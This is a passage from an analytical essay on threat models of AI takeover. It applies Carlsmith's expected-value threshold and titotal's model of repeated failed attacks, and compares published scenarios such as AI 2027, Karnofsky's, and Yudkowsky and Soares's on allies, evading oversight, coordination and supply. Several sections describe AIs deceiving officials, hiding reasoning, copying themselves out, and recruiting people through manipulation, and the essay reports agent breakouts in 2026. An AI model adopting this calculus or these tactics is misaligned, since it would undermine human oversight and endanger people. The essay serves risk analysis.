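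Carlsmith breaks that last condition into five parts. They are how content the AI would be without taking over, how much it wants what a takeover would bring, how unwilling it is to do what the plan requires, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. We can turn these into a threshold like the one for an officer deciding whether to join a coup. Let B be the value to the AI of the harmless alternative, W the value of a successful takeover after subtracting its dislike of the methods, and F the value of a failed attempt. The AI gains by trying, on average, if its chance of success *p* satisfies:

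*p* > (B − F) / (W − F)

An AI that values success at 100, failure at 0 and its present situation at 90 needs a better than 90% chance of success before it tries to take over. If it expects its developers to replace it soon with a model that has different goals, it might value not trying at only 5, and then a 6% chance is enough. If an aversion to lying and killing reduces the value of success from 100 to 60, an AI that values not trying at 50 needs an 83% chance instead of 50%.

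Carlsmith uses the framework to criticize the classic arguments about AI risk, which usually assume an AI that could take over easily and in many ways. Such an AI needs little motive, since it risks almost nothing by trying, and if it has a rule against one method, it can choose another. If an AI has only a 30% chance of success and two possible routes, the details of its motives matter much more, and developers have a better chance of blocking it. Carlsmith accepts that this weaker AI could still be dangerous, and thinks weaker AIs' motives matter a great deal because people will need their help to make stronger ones safe.

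The framework assumes that the AI estimates its own chances reasonably well. Sebastian did not, and Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, suggests that AI might not either. Training could produce a model that tends to seek power for its own sake and is very good at tasks such as hacking, but is poor at judging whether a given hack helps a larger plan. It could then carry out dangerous steps of a plan that has no realistic chance of success. Taylor expects this danger to come earlier than the danger from AIs that estimate their chances well. A doomed attempt can still kill many people, as at Mabila, where thousands died.

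### Would failed attempts warn people?

A low chance of success per attempt is less reassuring if AIs can keep trying. A hundred independent attempts with a 1% chance each have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Spain had a similar advantage in the Americas. Many expeditions financed themselves, so the Crown lost little when one disappeared, and another commander was usually ready to go.

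The odds of later attempts depend on what each side learns from earlier ones. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and defenders learn enough from each failure to halve the chance of the next. The total chance of success then never rises above about 2%, however many attempts there are. If the attacker instead learns more than the defenders, and its chance grows by half after each failure, it has about a 73% chance of succeeding within ten attempts.

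Early attempts sometimes taught the attackers more and sometimes the defenders. On Pizarro's second voyage, his men found an Inca port and acquired local boys whom they trained as interpreters, while the Incas did little to prepare for his return. But De Soto found the Apalachee ready to fight because they remembered Narváez's earlier expedition, and the Mapuche improved faster than the Spaniards they fought.

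The blogger titotal argues that weak AIs would probably give people plenty of warning. The argument starts from a common assumption, which titotal does not necessarily accept, that each advanced AI would single-mindedly pursue its own goal. Such an AI would have to fear other AIs as well as people, and its rivals might include its own next version. Waiting would make it stronger but give more rivals time to appear. In titotal's model, if all the AIs are equally strong, an AI's chance of winning everything is its chance of beating humanity divided by the number of AIs.

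Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of beating humanity today, and that chance doubles each year while the number of AIs grows by half. Its best strategy is to wait between six and seven years, until it is almost certain to beat humanity and has about a 7% chance of also beating its rival AIs. If instead its chance of beating humanity grows by half each year while the number of AIs doubles, its chance of beating both falls from 1% to 0.75% in the first year and keeps falling, so it should attack at once, however poor the odds. Titotal calls this the kamikaze scenario and expects it to produce a stream of failed attacks that people could hardly miss.

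The argument is persuasive for AIs that are weak, desperate and numerous. It applies less to an AI that improves quickly, since in the model that AI waits quietly. AIs might also cooperate. Titotal expects alliances between AIs to be unstable because each member plans to destroy the others eventually, and some might report their rivals to gain people's trust. But AIs with more modest goals would have less reason to betray each other. Titotal also considers a more worrying possibility, in which people are warned about the wrong AI because another AI arranges for a rival to fail publicly so that frightened governments will slow down its competitors.

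The summer of 2026 showed that warnings can arrive late. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a progress report a year after the book of that name, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) describe AI agents breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and hacking other companies in July. OpenAI did not disclose this until the end of July, and the public learned in August that it was worse than the first announcements suggested, so outsiders needed about three months to get a reasonably full account. There is no sign that the agents were trying to seize a country, but this was the kind of early misconduct that titotal expects. A warning helps only if it reaches people while they can still act, and even a very clear one may not be enough, as when Aurangzeb received one in 1686 and let the Company come back.

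### Forethought's estimate for small groups of people

All these calculations concern AI acting for itself. The most detailed recent figures for people using AI are Torges's estimates, which Forethought published on 26 November 2026. Torges puts the overall probability of fewer than 25 people controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This happens to match the result for five independent routes above, but Torges reached it by estimating a separate probability for each way it could happen.

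The two largest routes both involve a head of government. In one, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. In the other, the elected leader of a democracy works with a leading AI company to take power. Routes with only a company leader make up about a third of the total, mainly because the leader also has to get past the government. A chief executive has to complete all the steps described above, several of which a head of government can skip.

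The 23% applies only if superintelligence arrives this century and AI systems reliably do what their controllers want. If the first condition has an 80% chance, and the second a 50% chance given the first, worlds that meet both contribute about 9 percentage points to the overall probability. Most of the remaining probability would not be on safe outcomes, because it includes the worlds where AI does not obey anyone. The 23% therefore cannot be compared with or added to an estimate of takeover by misaligned AI without adjusting for the conditions.

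The simple model behind these figures takes Torges's more detailed gut estimates as its inputs. It can make those estimates consistent with each other but not more accurate. Small errors in the same direction also compound. If a route's probability is the product of three estimates and each is a fifth too high, the result is 73% too high. The ranking of the routes may be more useful than the total, because an error that affects every route equally doesn't change their order.

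## How published takeover scenarios treat these obstacles

Torges could give a numerical estimate for takeover without describing a takeover in detail. A scenario writer has to say what happens next, so readers can check what the scenario leaves out. Four accounts of takeover by misaligned AI range from a short argument about numbers to a month-by-month story.

### The four accounts

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI could win even if it was no cleverer than people. He supposed that training the first human-level AI would take 10^30 calculations and that running one copy would take 10^14 a second. The computing power used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year each, more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces.

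Karnofsky wrote, "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans". This is close to the simple model of conquest that Kokotajlo had criticized two years earlier, except that Karnofsky's AIs get their numbers by copying themselves.

Kokotajlo later helped write *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed of the four. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain finds signs in 2027 that its best system, Agent-4, is working against it. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the American government, and in 2028 it directs a huge build-up of factories and robots. In 2029 it merges with its Chinese rival, and in 2030 the merged AI kills nearly everyone with biological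 weapons.

The authors have since changed their dates more than once. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) reports that, a year after that note, their organization expected an AI able to match an AI company's research staff sometime in 2027. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%. These forecasts are all about when AI becomes capable, not how long the factories would then take.

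In Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI called Sable learns to hide its reasoning and copies itself onto outside computers. It raises money and acquires human helpers, many of whom don't know who they are working for. At first it avoids building a smarter successor, because it can't be sure the successor would share its goals. It then causes a pandemic that leaves people dependent on AI for treatment, so they give it more computers and build robots to replace lost workers. Eventually Sable works out how to make itself smarter, invents microscopic machines, and no longer needs people.

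The last account starts with weapons that armies have built for themselves. Steckler cites a 2026 LessWrong post, *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, as a summary of the field. In the version he considers most common, AI takes over drones and other systems that the armed forces have already handed to it. The best-developed example is Cotra's, in which rogue agents first capture an AI company and then the armed forces that depend on it.

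### Allies and oversight

In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs recruit people through manipulation, blackmail and "genuine promises" of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. These helpers rent servers and buy land for an "AI headquarters" where the AIs can work without anyone shutting them down. Karnofsky does not explain why people would believe the promises. Tlaxcala's rulers tried to bind the Spaniards through marriage and still misjudged what they were agreeing to, so a careful ally might well refuse the AIs' offer.

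In *AI 2027*, most of Agent-5's allies never learn that they have chosen a side. Agent-5 gives officials excellent advice and trades favours between senators. Its authors deliberately avoid giving it the power to talk anyone into anything, and think the story would work even if it were only as persuasive as "a typical corporate lobbyist". This is a better account than Karnofsky's of how an AI could gain allies, because nobody has to trust an AI that is openly rebelling. Agent-5 gains from America's rivalry with China much as Cortés gained from Tlaxcala's enmity with the Aztecs, although the Tlaxcalans knew they were dealing with a foreign army.

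There is now a little evidence that AIs can recruit people by deception. Yudkowsky and colleagues mention a July 2026 incident in which Anthropic's agents manipulated people into helping. But tricking someone into one action is much easier than keeping allies who might die for helping, which Cortés had to do.

All four accounts also explain why overseers might not stop the AI in time. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs' headquarters legally belongs to humans, and the AIs can fake ordinary work on a company's servers. He expects some warning signs but compares them with those before a revolution, when people can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly. By the time the authorities understood the threat, the AIs might have enough weapons and human allies to make the authorities hesitate to attack the headquarters.

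In *AI 2027*, oversight fails even though people get a warning. Researchers find suspicious patterns, someone leaks their memo to the press, and Congress issues subpoenas. The oversight committee carries on because the evidence is circumstantial and the leading Chinese company is only two months behind. Politicians in London likewise had years to reject Clive's conquests, but kept them for the revenue. Faster reporting would not have changed either decision, because both groups had incentives to go ahead.

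"AI 2027" is less consistent about bureaucracy. The Pentagon adopts AI slowly in late 2026 because of its procurement process, but in 2028 the government creates special economic zones where "red tape is waived". A frightened government could do this, as Ukraine's did when it cut its approval times for drones. But the waiver applies to new factories and laboratories, and an army also needs time to train people and reorganize its units.

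### Coordination and military adoption

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs cooperate against humanity, and suggests in a footnote that they could open email accounts and write to each other. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did find a way to exchange messages, which makes the suggestion look less flippant than it did in 2022. His assumption is still much stronger than the incident supports, because it requires AIs across the world to keep a common aim until they win.

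In *AI 2027*, 400,000 copies of Agent-5 share a memory bank and work as "a near-perfect hive mind". *AI 2027* mostly assumes this coordination, but explains in more detail how the rival American and Chinese AIs, which want different things but would rather not fight, reach a deal. They agree to design a new AI that serves both, then replace themselves with it chip by chip while each side checks the other. A side that cheated partway through would have to fight the part of its own infrastructure that already ran the new AI.

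This is a clever answer to unstable alliances, but it works only if the AIs can build a successor that reliably keeps an agreement. The authors say this is impossible today and expect it to become easy once someone has worked out how to control superintelligence.

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes what could happen without such a deal. An AI that took one country would have to pause before taking others, because the methods that work on a dictator differ from those that work on a democracy. Other AIs could use the pause to take countries of their own, leaving several AI-run states, each with a reason to oppose the rest.

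*AI 2027* covers military adoption in one paragraph. Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. The "top brass puts aside their discomfort" about removing humans from decisions. This cause is plausible, since Steckler himself expects a total war to remove much of the political resistance and bureaucracy. But *AI 2027* does not explain how the new weapons reach working units within about a year, or what happens to the guarded, offline equipment that armies already have.

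An AI might also take over civilian robots. A RAND paper warns that millions of general-purpose robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. Karnofsky imagines people building robots with back doors that let AIs take control. A robot already working in a power station could be very useful to an AI that needed to replace the staff, though a household robot would be a poor match for a tank.

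### Supply and production

Karnofsky's AIs "build more factories" and set up robots to make military equipment, but he says little about what their headquarters would consume and does not discuss electricity, spare parts or construction time. Yudkowsky and Soares have people run the economy for much of their story, which solves the supply problem until robots and then microscopic machines replace them. Fodor's objection applies again to the microscopic machines, because nobody knows how many slow experiments an AI would need to invent them.

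*AI 2027* does much better here. It cites the conversion of American industry in the Second World War and expects superintelligence to make a similar conversion faster. In the scenario, human workers build the factories, following instructions that Agent-5 gives them through phones and special glasses. By the end of 2028 the factories are making a million robots a month, and *AI 2027* expects the new economy to double in less than a year.

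In the story, factories have only about half a year to start producing robots, while Willow Run needed nearly a year and a half to produce its first bomber. Companies can convert a modern car plant faster than that, so AI-managed factories could plausibly be making their first robots by the end of 2028, though reaching full output by then would be much harder.

The difficulty of making a million robots a month also depends on what counts as a robot. The world already made 16 million drones in 2025, which is more than a million a month. But a million humanoids a month would require 72 million gearboxes a year of the type that limits humanoid production today, about 24 times what the world makes. The authors mention "a variety of robots" without giving the mix.

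The next part of the story is harder to reconcile with its stated growth rate. The authors put today's economic doubling time at about 20 years and say that growth in the story becomes about 1.5 orders of magnitude faster, or roughly 32 times, which gives a doubling time of seven or eight months. If robot production starts at a million a month and grows at that pace for 15 months, factories make about 32 million robots by the end of March 2030. Yet by early 2030 the robot economy has filled all its zones and "large parts of the ocean".

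For comparison, the world has more than a billion motor vehicles. Making a billion robots in those 15 months would require production to double every seven or eight weeks. The authors think production may eventually grow that fast, but this is much faster than the growth they say they are depicting. Unless the zones are small or the machines in the ocean are very large, the AI would run out of room later than 2030.

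### Holding what the AI has taken

Karnofsky defines defeat as a situation in which AIs could kill, enslave or contain everyone, and his account stops there. Cotra's route also ends when AIs seize hard power. Leaving out supply matters less if an AI captures an existing army, because it would get the army's depots and supply officers along with its weapons. But most of those officers are people, who might stop working once they realized what had happened.

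In *AI 2027* the AI holds power by making people comfortable. Displaced workers receive a generous income, and leaders keep up "a charade of doing their job". This resembles Spain's indirect rule in Peru. *AI 2027* doesn't describe any country refusing to host the factories, or any group attacking them. It relies on enormous profits and the complete capture of governments and the media. Given what happened in Peru and Iraq, it seems optimistic to expect everyone to accept new rulers because they are generous, although few people would rebel if they didn't know the AI was ruling them.

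After the killings, the AI doesn't need to govern anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares end their story in much the same way. Both stories therefore work only if machines can run the whole supply chain before the AI kills the workers.

The table compares the four accounts with Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups. "Answered" means the account explains how the obstacle is overcome, even if the explanation is doubtful. "Assumed" means the obstacle is overcome with little explanation, and "bypassed" means the route to takeover doesn't require overcoming it.

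| Account | Allies | Supply | Production | Oversight delay | Coordination | Military adoption | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Answered | Partly | Assumed | Answered | Assumed | Assumed | Absent |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Answered | Partly | Answered | Answered | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Answered | Partly | Assumed | Answered | Partly | Bypassed | Bypassed |
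| Military robots, Cotra's route | Bypassed | Absent | Bypassed | Answered | Answered | Answered | Absent |
| AI-enabled coups | Answered | Assumed | Partly | Answered | Answered | Partly | Partly |

All five scenarios explain how the plotters avoid being stopped before they succeed, but none fully explains supply. This omission is easiest to justify when people plan the coup, since a head of government already has an army with fuel and food. *AI 2027* also has a "slowdown" ending in which humans keep control of AI. According to a summary of *AI 2027*, superintelligence in that ending answers to a committee of company leaders and officials, who hold "power over the fate of humanity" and so also don't need secret factories.

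### Kaveh's objection

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, accepts in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026) that superintelligence is possible. He complains that writers of takeover scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on how an AI becomes misaligned and then "two or three vague paragraphs" on how it kills everyone. Taking *AI 2027* as his main example, he argues that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilization takes a long time, and that nobody could prepare a coordinated global attack without being caught.

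He is right that the killing in *AI 2027* takes up only one short paragraph. The build-up gets much more space, including a discussion of how fast robots could multiply. *AI 2027* gives the AI about two years to copy the world's supply chains, so it is unfair to suggest that this happens overnight. His first objection is still strong against the date. He points out that the AI kills people in 2030 because its expansion has reached them by then. If the expansion took ten years longer, the AI would not have that reason to kill them until 2040.

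George Hotz, whose company makes a device about as complex as a phone, gives a manufacturer's view in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026). He is responding to a later scenario that includes a picture of a data centre in the ocean, and asks, "Did you consider the barnacles?" He also describes suppliers sending the wrong part and a device failing at random after 20 minutes. Hotz accepts that people can manage all these problems, but argues that human speed is usually not what limits how fast they are solved. A capable AI would make fewer ordering mistakes and might diagnose the fault sooner, but it would still have to wait for the replacement part.

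Kaveh's second objection depends on who controls the government. In *AI 2027*, governments openly approve the factories and investors pay for them, so the AI has to hide only its intentions and its final weapon. By then it also runs much of the security system that would look for the weapon.

States have kept large secrets in similar conditions. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and Western governments grasped its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. That programme had a state to protect it, so Kaveh's argument is stronger against Karnofsky's headquarters or Sable's early operations, where an AI has to hide from governments that still function, though "impossible logistics" is too strong even there.

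In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that the biological attack is "far from the slam-dunk" that the story describes. If technology advances as far as it does in the story, defenders will have it too. Medicine in the story has cured most diseases by 2029, so doctors would presumably be much better at detecting and treating new ones.

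The best reply to Buterin is that defenders would need AI that was loyal to them. In *AI 2027* the AI planning the attack has replaced both the American and the Chinese systems, so it also controls the defence. Karnofsky likewise argued that a balance of power between companies and countries would not help if their AIs cooperated against people. Buterin's objection would be much stronger if there were several independently trained AIs, or simple protections such as air filters that work without AI.

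### RAND's test of extinction

RAND examined the physical limits more systematically in a 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon supposed that an AI wanted to kill everyone and then asked whether it could do so with nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate. Vermeer summarized the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

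A nuclear attack would probably fail to kill everyone. The world has a little more than 12,000 warheads, and people are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all. The researchers judged that fallout and a nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors too. Disease is more dangerous, but even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive. The AI would then have to find them or make sure they couldn't recover.

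The climate route is to release industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. The researchers could not rule it out, because enough of these gases might leave nowhere on Earth cool enough to live. But an AI would need to control a large chemical industry, which would be hard to hide from a working government.

According to the researchers, an AI taking any of these routes would have to aim for extinction, control the relevant physical systems, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after society collapsed. The last three requirements correspond closely to the obstacles of production, allies and supply. The report did not prove extinction impossible, but it makes extinction look much harder than a single dramatic weapon would suggest. *AI 2027* deserves some credit here, because its scenario includes drones that go after the survivors.

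However, extinction is much harder to achieve than takeover. An AI that controlled the world's governments, armies and power stations would not lose control because 800,000 people were hiding in remote places. In *AI 2027*, the AI gains that control more than two years before it kills anyone. RAND's findings are therefore good evidence against a quick extinction but much weaker evidence against an AI takeover.

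### When is it enough to call a scenario an illustration?

*AI 2027* says it is "not particularly attached" to its version. It compares predicting a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the chess moves of a much better player. You can be confident the better player will win without knowing how. On this view, a gap in one story is weak evidence that the danger is small, because the AI would see the gap too and choose another route.

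Kaveh replies that the physical world is not a chessboard. Chess gives both players equal pieces and shows them the whole position. A superb player who starts with only a king and a few pawns can lose to a mediocre one. The comparison therefore works best when the AI already has plenty of resources, as it does in *AI 2027* once governments trust it, and works badly when the AI has just escaped onto a few rented computers.

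In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares draw a comparison with Aztecs who saw the first Spanish ships and could not have guessed what a gun would do. That is a fair warning about unknown technology, but Spanish guns were few and slow to fire, and most of the soldiers who took Tenochtitlan were local. The Aztecs already knew that Tlaxcala hated them. Defenders who can't predict a new weapon can still work out whom their opponent would need to recruit.

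One way to test a takeover scenario is to remove a step and see whether the AI still ends up in control. If the biological weapon in *AI 2027* fails, the AI still governs through the officials who trust it, so the defence holds against Buterin's objection. If the robots take ten years longer, the AI needs human workers for ten more years, but it might keep them working without their knowing whom they serve. If officials stop trusting Agent-5 in late 2027, the plan probably fails, because *AI 2027* concedes that people could still "pull the plug" at that stage. Critics therefore most need to attack the political step, which *AI 2027* explains in more detail than the killing.

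The defence fails when every route meets the same obstacle. Any AI that kills the people who run its power supply must have machines to replace them, whatever weapon it uses. A writer who leaves this out has omitted a step that every extinction scenario needs.

It also fails when people use the scenario to support a date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. The robot economy of *AI 2027* can't support that forecast, because even in the story its factories take longer to build. A takeover that soon would have to use existing weapons, data centres and people, so deceiving officials and recruiting human help would matter much more than making robots.
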